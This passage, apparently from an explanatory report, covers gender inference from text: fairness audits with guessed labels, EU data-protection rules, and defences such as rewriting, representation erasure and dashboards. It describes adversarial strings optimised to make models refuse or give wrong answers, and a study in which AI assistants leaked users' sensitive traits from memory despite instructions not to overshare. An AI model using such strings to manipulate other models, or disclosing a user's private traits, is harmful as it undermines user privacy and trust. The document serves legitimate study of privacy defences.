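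Changes to the rules on access requests could make a bigger practical difference. The Commission's proposal would let companies resist requests made for reasons other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. A rejected applicant who suspects that software classified her as a woman would be making that kind of request. The Council of the EU supports simpler rules for "unfounded or excessive" requests, so her chances may depend on how the final text defines those words. The Commission did not assess the package's impact before proposing it, and the Council's *Guidance for further work* (2026) records that many member states complained about this, especially regarding the GDPR changes.

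## Guessing gender in order to detect unfairness

A company that doesn't know which of its users are women can't easily tell whether it treats them worse than men. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking job seekers for their gender in September 2021 because it didn't want recruiters to take gender into account. That made it harder to check whether its recruiters and its recommendation software favoured men. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) therefore guessed the missing genders from first names.

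Kaya and Bogers found that if recruiters had contacted only the software's top suggestions, a woman would have had about 70% of a man's chance of hearing from them. The figure was 81% when recruiters searched without the software's help, and 85% when they looked at its suggestions and then searched for more candidates. These ratios compare the people contacted with everyone whose CV was online, so they partly reflect which kinds of jobs employers were filling. The trends were the same when Kaya and Bogers used only candidates who had stated their gender.

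Most research on this kind of audit uses names or addresses to guess gender or race. A first name is usually a stronger clue to gender than a short text, so auditors with only users' writing would face the same problems, often more severely.

### The argument for guessing

The case for guessing gender in an audit depends on several claims:

- A company should find out whether its service treats women worse than men.
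- To do so, it has to compare women's results with men's.
- For that, it needs to know each user's gender.
- It can't find this out by asking.
- Guesses are accurate enough to reveal unfair treatment.
- The audit does more good than the guessing does harm.

Most people would agree that companies should check for unfairness in hiring or lending, although an audit helps women only if the company acts on the result. An auditor can compare real users' results or test the service with invented users. Comparing real users' results requires only an overall figure for women and one for men, which an auditor can sometimes estimate without keeping a gender label for anyone.

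Companies can often ask people for this information instead of guessing it. Jobindex used to ask but chose to stop. According to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018), even US lenders, which generally can't ask for an applicant's race, could invite applicants to state it voluntarily for compliance checks. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* calls self-identification clearly the best method, but notes that it isn't feasible in large studies of historical publications.

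The harm depends on what happens to the guesses. If an auditor deletes them after calculating two averages, nobody is treated differently because of a wrong label. But the company may be tempted to keep them. In *What's in a Name?*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained models on the names of over 100 million Yahoo and AOL users to infer the gender of people who hadn't stated it, and gave fairness checks as a reason. A company could also use the same models to choose advertisements.

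The benefits are also uneven. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 598 papers on search and recommendation systems, 73 of which used a gender variable. Most of the papers that discussed gender relied on two categories. An audit with only two labels can't show whether the service treats non-binary people worse.

### How random errors shrink a gap

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for loans, and the lender approves 50% of the women and 60% of the men. An auditor uses a classifier that mislabels the gender of a random 10% of each group.

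The people labelled "female" are 900 women, of whom the lender approved 450, and 100 men, of whom it approved 60. Their approval rate is therefore 51%. By the same arithmetic, the rate for people labelled "male" is 59%. A gap of 10 points looks like one of 8:

apparent gap = true gap × (share of men among those labelled "male" − share of men among those labelled "female")

apparent gap = 10 × (90% − 10%) = 8 points

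An auditor would also need about 56% more applicants to distinguish an 8-point gap from chance than to distinguish a 10-point gap. The distortion is greater if one group is much smaller than the other. With 100 women and 900 men, as in the earlier forum example, the apparent gap is just under 5 points.

An auditor who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation and divide 8 by 0.8 to recover the true gap. But those rates usually come from people who have stated their gender, and they may not apply to everyone else. Kaya and Bogers's method failed to label 5.5% of the people it was tested on, who had all stated their gender, but apparently failed to label about 38% of the job seekers who had not.

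### How errors can enlarge, hide or reverse a gap

The calculation assumes that the lender approved mislabelled women as often as other women, and mislabelled men as often as other men. If it didn't, the same 10% of wrong labels can produce very different results:

| Approved among the 100 mislabelled women | Approved among the 100 mislabelled men | Rate for "women" | Rate for "men" | Apparent gap |
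|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 51% | 59% | 8 points |
| 100 | 0 | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| 25 | 75 | 55% | 55% | None |
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 50% | 10 points in women's favour |

The true rates are 50% and 60% in every row. A system that rewards masculine writing would enlarge the apparent gap, because it would approve the women whom a text classifier labels as men and reject the men labelled as women. A manager who penalises women for writing bluntly would shrink the apparent gap, because many of the women he rejected would appear as men in the audit.

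Chen and colleagues analysed this problem for race, using the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and everyone else belongs to group B. If the neighbourhoods are the same size, the lender approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who guesses race from neighbourhood labels everyone in the rich one "A" and everyone in the poor one "B", and so measures a gap of 100 points.

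The same thing can happen with writing. The company in the netball example interviewed 20% of women and 90% of men, because it rejected everyone who mentioned netball. An auditor who used netball to guess applicants' gender would see interview rates of 0% for women and 100% for men.

Chen and colleagues' second example shows that an audit can overstate the gap even when the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. The lender approves 80% of group B and 70% of group A in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% of group B and 20% of group A in the poor one. Group B's overall approval rate is still 10 points lower because most of its members live in the poor neighbourhood, but the audit estimates a gap of 46 points.

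### Using probabilities instead of labels

Chen and colleagues propose weighting each person by the probability of belonging to a group:

estimated approval rate for women = Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that applicant i is a woman, and yᵢ is 1 if the lender approved the application and 0 if it didn't. In the first neighbourhood example, the equivalent calculation for race gives exactly the right answer, 40 points, because the lender's decisions depended only on the neighbourhood.

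The method does worse when decisions depend on gender itself. In the loan example with random errors, it reduces the apparent gap from 8 points to 6.4, although the true gap is 10. This makes it a poor way to measure direct discrimination, where women do worse than men with identical cues.

Real data confirm that neither approach is reliably better. Chen and colleagues studied about 17 million US mortgage applications in which people had reported their own race. Labels based on where applicants lived exaggerated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Counting only people whose race seemed more certain made the exaggeration worse, and the strictest threshold excluded 63% of applicants.

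US regulators used a similar method, based on surnames and addresses, to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company. Critics said the method overstated racial disparities.

In *Who Gets Counted?*, the labels erred in the other direction. Among 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, the study measured how much more often Black voters than White voters registered as Democrats. The true gap was 53 percentage points. Labels from every tool tested, including three language models, understated it by 36% to 65%, and weighting understated it by even more. A statistical method that estimates race and party registration together came within three points, but the paper notes that no validated equivalent exists for gender. So an auditor who guesses gender can't assume that the true gap is either larger or smaller than the apparent one.

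### Whom the tools misclassify or leave out

*Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compared guesses from names with how 19,924 social science authors described themselves. The most popular tool, genderize.io, was wrong about 4.6% of them overall. But it was wrong about women 3.5 times as often as about men, and it mislabelled 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. It was also wrong about all 139 non-binary authors.

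Suppose a lender approves 60% of Chinese men and 50% of Chinese women, with equal numbers of each. Even if the errors were otherwise random, these error rates would shrink the apparent gap from 10 points to less than 5. An audit with high overall accuracy could therefore miss discrimination against Chinese women. Lockhart and colleagues argue that better statistics can't remove such differences, because some names reveal less about gender than others. Among other things, they recommend using the guesses for group estimates instead of individual labels, and in some cases not guessing at all.

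Leaving uncertain cases blank can distort an audit too. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Unknown" for 92% of 10,000 Chinese names, many of them chosen because both women and men use them. When the same model classified voters by race, it gave no usable label to about half of them, and it was especially likely to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters. White voters appeared to be 10.3 years older than Black voters on average, when the true difference was 4.3 years. Most of that error came from the voters the model left unlabeled.

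Researchers also use language models to check other tools. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) used two small models, along with human annotators, to assess a program that guesses gender from user names. The program scored 92% for men and 68% for women on a measure that combines the share of each group it finds with how often its label is right. These scores measure agreement with people's guesses, not with what users say about their own gender.

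### Correcting a ranking with guesses

Some companies may want to use the guesses to correct unfairness as well as to measure it. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested this in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, using an algorithm that LinkedIn developed for recruiters' search results. The algorithm reorders a list so that each group's share near the top matches its share of all candidates. If half of the candidates are women, at least five of the first ten must be women. But if the software has labelled two highly ranked men "female", three women are enough to meet the target.

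Ghosh and colleagues applied the algorithm to rankings of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrians, with gender and race guessed from names or faces. The algorithm made the chess ranking much fairer when it had accurate labels, but guessed labels removed most of this benefit, and one combination of name-based tools made the ranking less fair than the original. Those tools had labelled a few strong male players "female", so the algorithm moved women up less than it should have. They also labelled 17 White or Asian men as Hispanic, which left Hispanic men worse represented near the top than in the original ranking.

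The results for equestrians were better overall, but the tools still failed some groups. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't use guesses in such algorithms unless the guesses are extremely accurate. An algorithm could allow for uncertainty, but it would then be fair only on average over many rankings, and could still be unfair to someone who applies for one job.

### Other ways to audit

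**Voluntary self-report** gives people a choice and lets non-binary people describe themselves. Its privacy drawback is that the company holds an accurate record of gender, which it needs to keep away from the people and software making decisions. The results can also mislead if the company's treatment of people affects whether they answer. Suppose the lender approves 50% of women and asks for applicants' gender after its decision. If 40% of approved women but only 20% of rejected women answer, the approval rate among women who answered is 67%. Asking before the decision avoids this problem, but people who answer may still differ from those who don't.

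Self-reported gender may also be the wrong measure if unfair treatment depends on how someone appears to others. Ghosh and colleagues note that Airbnb deliberately uses perceived demographics to check whether hosts discriminate against guests.

A trusted third party could collect users' gender and use codes to match it to their results from the company. It would return only an approval rate for each group, so the company wouldn't be given any individual's gender. But a leak from the third party could expose both gender and results, and the approval rates could reveal someone's gender if a group were very small. The audit would also miss people who declined to answer and anyone whose records couldn't be matched. Encryption could in principle hide each side's data from the other, but Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that suitable secure methods were lacking.

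**Aggregate estimates** make it unnecessary to store individual labels. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) proposes an approach based on quantification, which means estimating a group's share of a population without trying to classify each member correctly. In the loan example with random errors, the classifier labels 46.4% of approved applicants "female". It labels 90% of women and 10% of men that way, so the actual share of women is:

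(46.4% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 45.5%

That is 500 of the 1,100 approved applicants, which is correct. The company can delete each guess right after counting it, but it still has to run every applicant's data through a classifier. The estimate will be wrong if the classifier's error rates differ between approved and rejected applicants.

**Tests with invented users** are the best option for privacy, because they need no real person's data. The earlier study of salary advice used invented users and changed only the candidate's gender. Researchers can also test whether a classifier can work out an invented user's sex from a chatbot's replies. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) found that one simple classifier was right 55% of the time for Llama 3.1, slightly but significantly better than chance. The classifier's accuracy was close to 50%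 for Ministral and Gemma 2.

Such tests can show that a gender cue changes the result, but the size of the effect may depend on the cue, as the earlier studies of chatbots found. They can also miss unfairness towards real users. Recruiters using Jobindex contacted women less often than men, but changing the name on an invented CV would not have affected their searches, because Jobindex hid candidates' names from them.

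### The AI Act's permission to look for bias

Checking for bias on other traits can require special category data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than gender. The EU's AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to look for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. This covered developers of software that screens job applicants, but not employers that only used the software.

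In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it. The EU's data protection authorities responded in January that such processing should remain limited to what is strictly necessary, National Law Review reports. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept that limit. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

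The new Article 4a replaces the original rule, Article 10(5). It also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models, if the possible bias could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It doesn't oblige these additional organisations to look for bias. Anyone who relies on the permission must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough;
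- limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example with pseudonyms;
- restrict and document who has access to it;
- keep it from other parties;
- delete it once the bias has been corrected or its retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- record why using it was strictly necessary.

These conditions favour tests with invented users, since a company has to explain why such tests wouldn't be enough. The conditions also make it difficult to use a trusted third party, because a company can't rely on Article 4a to send special category data to an outside auditor.

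A company that compares only women and men doesn't need this permission, because gender isn't special category data, but it still needs one of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds. Article 4a becomes relevant when the company wants to know whether Black women or lesbians fare worse than other women. A comparison of women and men may not reveal this, and *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that a model can look acceptable for every trait an audit covers while harming a subgroup.

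The article doesn't specifically mention inferred data. Inferring someone's race or sexual orientation is a form of processing, so the permission may cover it. But a company would struggle to show that a guess was strictly necessary if it could have asked the person, or if the guess was too unreliable to reveal the bias.

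## Preventing or limiting the inference

An auditor may have a reason to guess a writer's gender, but writers who keep their gender private want the guess to fail, and many companies have no good use for it. Interventions can change the text, the model's internals, what a chatbot does with its estimate, or the company's rules.

If half of a forum's members are women, random guessing gives the right gender half the time, so a defence against gender inference works best when it reduces a classifier's accuracy to about 50%. Reducing accuracy to 10% would not protect members better, because anyone who noticed could reverse the classifier's answers and be right 90% of the time.

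### Removing identifiers

Most anonymisation tools mask names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items in a text. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, tested one such tool, made by Microsoft, on 426 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 inferred eight traits of the writers, including sex, age and location. It was right 86.7% of the time before masking and 66.3% after. These tools miss phrases like "my husband and I", which can reveal the writer's sex but contain no name or address to mask.

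### Rewriting with a language model

Staab and colleagues' alternative uses two language models. One guesses the writer's traits and explains its reasoning, and the other rewrites the passages that revealed them. The cycle then repeats on the new text. With GPT-4 in both roles, the accuracy of guesses fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Without the guesses, the rewriting model did about 10 points worse. Fifty people judged samples of synthetic comments and considered 93% of the rewritten ones usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% of those from Microsoft's tool.

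Each round cost up to 3.5 cents per comment, so five rounds on a history of 450 comments could have cost $79. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, did nearly as well as GPT-4. A writer who can run it on her own hardware doesn't have to send her posts to a company that could make the same guesses.

Rewriting can't remove some cues. In one case, the system removed every mention of the writer being female from a comment about shades of lipstick, and GPT-4 still guessed her sex from the topic. She would have had to write about something else to hide it. A rewritten post also stays the same while models improve, so a later model may infer what the rewrite hid from earlier ones.

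*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines more precise rewriting with a way to make a model refuse to guess personal attributes. The rewriting method, TRACE, gives the rewriting model the words that weighed most in a small model's calculation just before its guess, along with a step-by-step explanation of how the guess follows from the text. The instructions allow replacing "my husband and I" with "my partner and I", but not with "my wife and I", which would be false.

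TRACE cut the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, an older open model, at guessing gender from 79% to 53%. The sample seems to be small, since these percentages match 42 and 28 correct guesses out of 53, but the second figure is close to chance. In one example, a man recalls his teenage love of Bond films and calls himself "a bloke in Montreal". TRACE changed this to "a person in a city" who loved "famous movies", and the model's guess changed from male to female because the text now seemed emotional and expressive. The rewrite protected his privacy, but it also removed the point of his comment and led the model to misgender him.

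The other half, RPS, adds a string of characters to the text without changing the rest. A program finds the string by swapping in random fragments and keeping any change that makes the model more likely to start its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize". With the string in place, Llama 2 13B never gave the right gender, compared with 53% of the time under TRACE. That gap overstates the advantage of RPS, because a profiler who gets a refusal can guess at random and be right half the time. The more important difference is that a refusal leaves the gender field blank instead of putting a false label in it, as a wrong guess does.

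Finding the string requires access to a model's output probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, although strings found on one open model often worked on others. Profilers can also remove suspicious passages before analyzing the text. When Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o do this, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy across all traits rose from 0% to 34%, compared with 57% for undefended text.

Qwen 2.5 tended to answer even after starting to refuse, so the researchers looked for strings that produced a wrong answer instead, such as "male" for a woman. This method deliberately misgenders people, and when a trait has two options, anyone who knows the method was used can reverse the wrong answer to get the right one.

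### Editing only a few posts

Editing a few old posts might be enough to prevent a prediction of someone's sex, even if they have posted for years. Khan and colleagues traced a typical prediction to about 3% of a user's posts, or roughly 14 comments for someone with 450.

In one experiment, researchers took 30 Reddit users whose age or sex their system had inferred correctly, deleted the posts it had cited, and ran it again from the beginning. It was still correct in 73.3% of cases, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of posts at random. Deleting the cited posts rather than random ones therefore accounts for about 15 points of the 27-point fall. The rest could be due to losing any posts, or to the system giving different answers on different runs.

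Deleting posts usually didn't change the guess because long histories repeat the same information. A woman who deletes her posts about pregnancy may have mentioned her husband elsewhere. Khan and colleagues therefore suggest repeatedly finding the most revealing posts, changing them, and checking again. They tested one round of deletion and no rewriting, so it is unclear how many rounds a typical user would need. Someone may also have copied the original posts before the user changed them.

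### Who has to do the work, and whose style disappears

All of these methods rely on people to protect their own privacy, and people are not good at it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short synthetic comments and asked which traits a language model could infer from them. Participants spotted the right trait 48% of the time, while random answers would have scored 40%. The researchers then told them the trait and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's.

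Paraphrasing was the most popular strategy but the least effective, because people reworded the text without removing the clue. Replacing a specific detail with a general one, or making the statement ambiguous, worked about twice as often. Real users would probably do worse than the participants, since nobody tells them which trait to hide.

Software has a style of its own, which is a drawback of using it for the rewriting, despite ChatGPT's higher success rate. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to polish people's writing, without telling the models to hide anything. Classifiers trained on the original texts were worse at identifying the writers' gender from the polished versions, with their average score falling from 0.69 to 0.62, where guessing would give about 0.50. They also labelled more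 of the writers "male". This supports the objection that the supposedly neutral style is closer to men's, so women lose more of their own voice.

However, the shift towards "male" was small, and the man who liked Bond films was relabelled as "female". The remaining score of 0.62 may also understate what polished text reveals, because a classifier trained on polished texts might learn cues that the original classifiers missed.

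The objection is stronger for minority dialects, which Sourati and colleagues did not test. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) uses Twitter data in which the race labels largely track the difference between African-American English and standard American English. To hide race in such tweets, a rewriting tool would have to replace the dialect. Someone posting in a hostile forum might accept that for one comment, but a platform that did it to everyone by default would remove Black users' way of writing to protect them from its own or other people's software.

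### Removing gender inside a model

A company can leave the text unchanged and try to remove gender from the model that processes it. For example, a program that scores job applications first converts each one into a list of numbers. If those numbers contain no information about gender, a score calculated from them cannot depend on it.

Elazar and Goldberg tested a popular way of preventing this inference. They trained a network on equal numbers of tweets by women and men to tell whether a tweet had mentioned another user, a task unrelated to gender. A separate classifier could still recover the writer's gender from the numbers the network computed for each tweet 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

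Elazar and Goldberg then trained the network against an adversary, a classifier that tried to predict gender from the same numbers. Each time the adversary improved, training adjusted the network to make the adversary fail, and its accuracy soon stayed near 50%. But when they stopped the training and built a new classifier, it was right 58.5% of the time. About five-sixths of the original advantage over chance had survived, while accuracy on the main task had fallen from 77.5% to 75.6%. The network had learned to defeat one specific adversary, which left cues that another classifier could find. Using larger adversaries, or several at once, helped somewhat but never removed all the cues.

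Even 58.5% accuracy on a single tweet can pose a privacy risk, because a classifier can combine its predictions across many tweets by the same person. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets would be right about 96% of the time. They aren't independent, because the classifier will repeatedly misclassify people whose style is unusual for their gender, so the actual gain would be smaller.

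Later methods offer a mathematical guarantee against linear classifiers, such as the probes described earlier. The weights of such a classifier define a direction in the space that the numbers describe. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced INLP, which trains one to predict gender, removes the direction it used, and repeats the process because several directions can each carry part of the information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing only the difference between the two groups' averages protected about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the information less.

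*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change that achieves this kind of protection. If x′ is the list of numbers after the change, then

average of x′ for women = average of x′ for men

Once LEACE has made the averages equal for women and men, a linear classifier trained in the usual way can't predict gender any better than one that ignores the text. But the two groups can still differ in other ways. Suppose one of the numbers is either 3 or −3 for women, equally often, and either 1 or −1 for men, equally often. Both averages are zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove. Yet a classifier that squares the number gets 9 for every woman and 1 for every man, so it can always tell them apart. Even a cut-off at 2 would label 75% of an evenly split group correctly, because LEACE's guarantee concerns the average penalty that training minimises, not accuracy.

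The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines how a trait can remain recoverable within the groups that matter for a task. Suppose a number averages 1 for female engineers and −1 for male engineers, and the reverse for nurses. If the four groups are the same size, women and men both average zero, but a recruiter who knows that an applicant is an engineer can still use the number to infer the applicant's gender.

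*Shielded Representations* (2023) uses neural networks instead of linear classifiers to find what to remove, which can catch more complicated patterns. As with adversarial training, a different network may still find information the first one missed. Complete removal would also make a chatbot less useful to some people. A French user who had said she was a woman would want the model to use that information when choosing between *prêt* and *prête*.

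### Refusals, memory and revealing replies

Developers can train a chatbot to refuse when someone asks it to guess a stranger's gender. That would hinder casual profiling, though not by people who run open models themselves. Refusals do much less about the estimate a model makes of its own user, because that estimate can remain in the activations and affect answers to other questions. As described earlier, attempts to steer models towards making no estimate of the user's gender also largely failed.

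Rules about what a chatbot may remember can at least stop a guess from lasting beyond one conversation. But they are hard to enforce, as the study of ChatGPT's memory found sensitive entries that users had apparently not requested. A rule that bans only the name of a trait still allows the chatbot to store the evidence for it.

In October, *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an AI assistant's replies can reveal about the user it writes for. The researchers gave assistants a synthetic user's memory containing three records that pointed to one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. The assistants then answered routine messages about hotels, travel and meals on the user's behalf, none of which required those records. Another model read only the reply and made up to three guesses about the sender. From the rate at which it named the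 trait, the researchers subtracted the rate at which it did so when the memory contained no such records.

These are the results when the assistants had instructions not to overshare:

| Assistant | Reply named the trait | Trait could be guessed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
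| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The assistants usually gave the trait away by trying to help. For a user with diabetes, one assistant asked a work contact for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. Each case counts as a leak if any of five replies revealed the trait, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. Neither more reasoning nor deleting the trait's name from the records reliably reduced leaks. When one guess was allowed, GPT-6.1 Sol's leak rate was 21.0% with the name and 20.6% without it.

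Huang and colleagues did not test gender, but it could leak in a similar way. An assistant that asks a colleague for pasteurised food and extra legroom may reveal that its user is pregnant, and therefore probably a woman. A memory without the word "female" can still suggest the user's gender if it mentions a husband or a women's football team.

The researchers suggest giving the assistant only the memories a task requires, and asking the user before sending a reply that might reveal something. They haven't tested either idea. Telling the assistants not to overshare had almost no effect on whether they met users' stated requirements, but that measure doesn't count unrequested help, so it can't show how much useful help the instruction suppressed.

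### Letting users see and change the estimate

A chatbot could show users its estimates of their gender and other attributes. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built such a display for Llama 2 13B. They generated conversations with imaginary users and trained probes to read gender, age, education and social class from the model's activations. The dashboard showed the current estimates beside the chat. If a user changed an estimate, the system shifted the activations in ten layers and produced a new answer. In tests on 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, GPT-4 correctly identified 93% of the time which answer the system had written for a woman and which for a man.

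Nineteen people then tried the dashboard while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Averaged over gender, age and education, the estimates were right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women. One man, who had never mentioned his gender, kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as female. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Another participant, a woman who also got better answers with the male setting, said it made her sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile".

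The main weakness of the dashboard as a remedy is that the woman had to misgender herself to escape the bias it revealed. The dashboard also turns a hidden estimate into an explicit label that a company could store, and some participants worried about advertisers getting it. It had no non-binary option, because the artificial conversations had confused being non-binary with sexual orientation. Even so, participants strongly wanted to see the estimates, with an average rating of 6.1 out of 7. Most of them were students or researchers, and the model is old, so people might respond differently to a commercial version.

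A dashboard could help most in answering the objection that blocking inferences makes chatbots less useful for health and safety. The right medical advice sometimes depends on a person's sex, and the man who was recommended dresses would have welcomed recommendations for men. The user can usually state the trait, or the chatbot can ask, which is more accurate than guessing. Chen and colleagues found that people liked being able to set the trait with a click.

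Asking people about a trait works less well when they don't recognise it or can't bring themselves to mention it. Sourati and colleagues warn that uniform writing could hide signs of depression or suicidal thoughts. This is a good reason not to polish every message automatically, and perhaps to let a chatbot respond to signs of distress. It doesn't justify keeping a gender label, because a chatbot doesn't need one to notice that someone is in danger.

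### What a company can decide not to do

The simplest measure is not to run a gender classifier. This requires building nothing, protects people who have never heard of attribute inference, and doesn't alter anyone's writing. The company loses the value of the gender label, but for many advertisements the label adds little to what the company could learn from users' interests.

If a company keeps a label, it can restrict what staff and software do with it. X, for example, could stop using its gender guesses to rank posts even if it still used them for advertising. Deleting labels after a set time also helps, especially for transgender users, whose old labels could expose them. But deleting a label achieves little if the company keeps all the posts, because an off-the-shelf model can produce the label again. An effective time limit has to cover the posts too, and users may not want to lose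 them.

When a company needs to know people's gender, it can ask, with a text box for those whose answer isn't on the list and an option to leave the question blank. Free text lets people describe themselves as they wish, as Hamidi and colleagues recommended, but it makes statistics harder because someone has to group the answers. Software that sorted them all into "female" and "male" would misgender the people the box was for. If the company only wants to know how to address someone, it can use the answer as written.

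None of this ensures equal treatment. As the netball example showed, a model can still favour men after the employer has deleted the gender field. Companies therefore need to check not only the data but also whether women and men get interviews at the same rate, or the same salary advice for the same qualifications. Such tests also show where removing a trait from a model is worthwhile, since a trace of gender that a probe can detect may have no effect on the replies. Invented users are enough for a first test, but to find out how the system treats people whose writing the designers didn't anticipate, the company would also need volunteers willing to state their gender.
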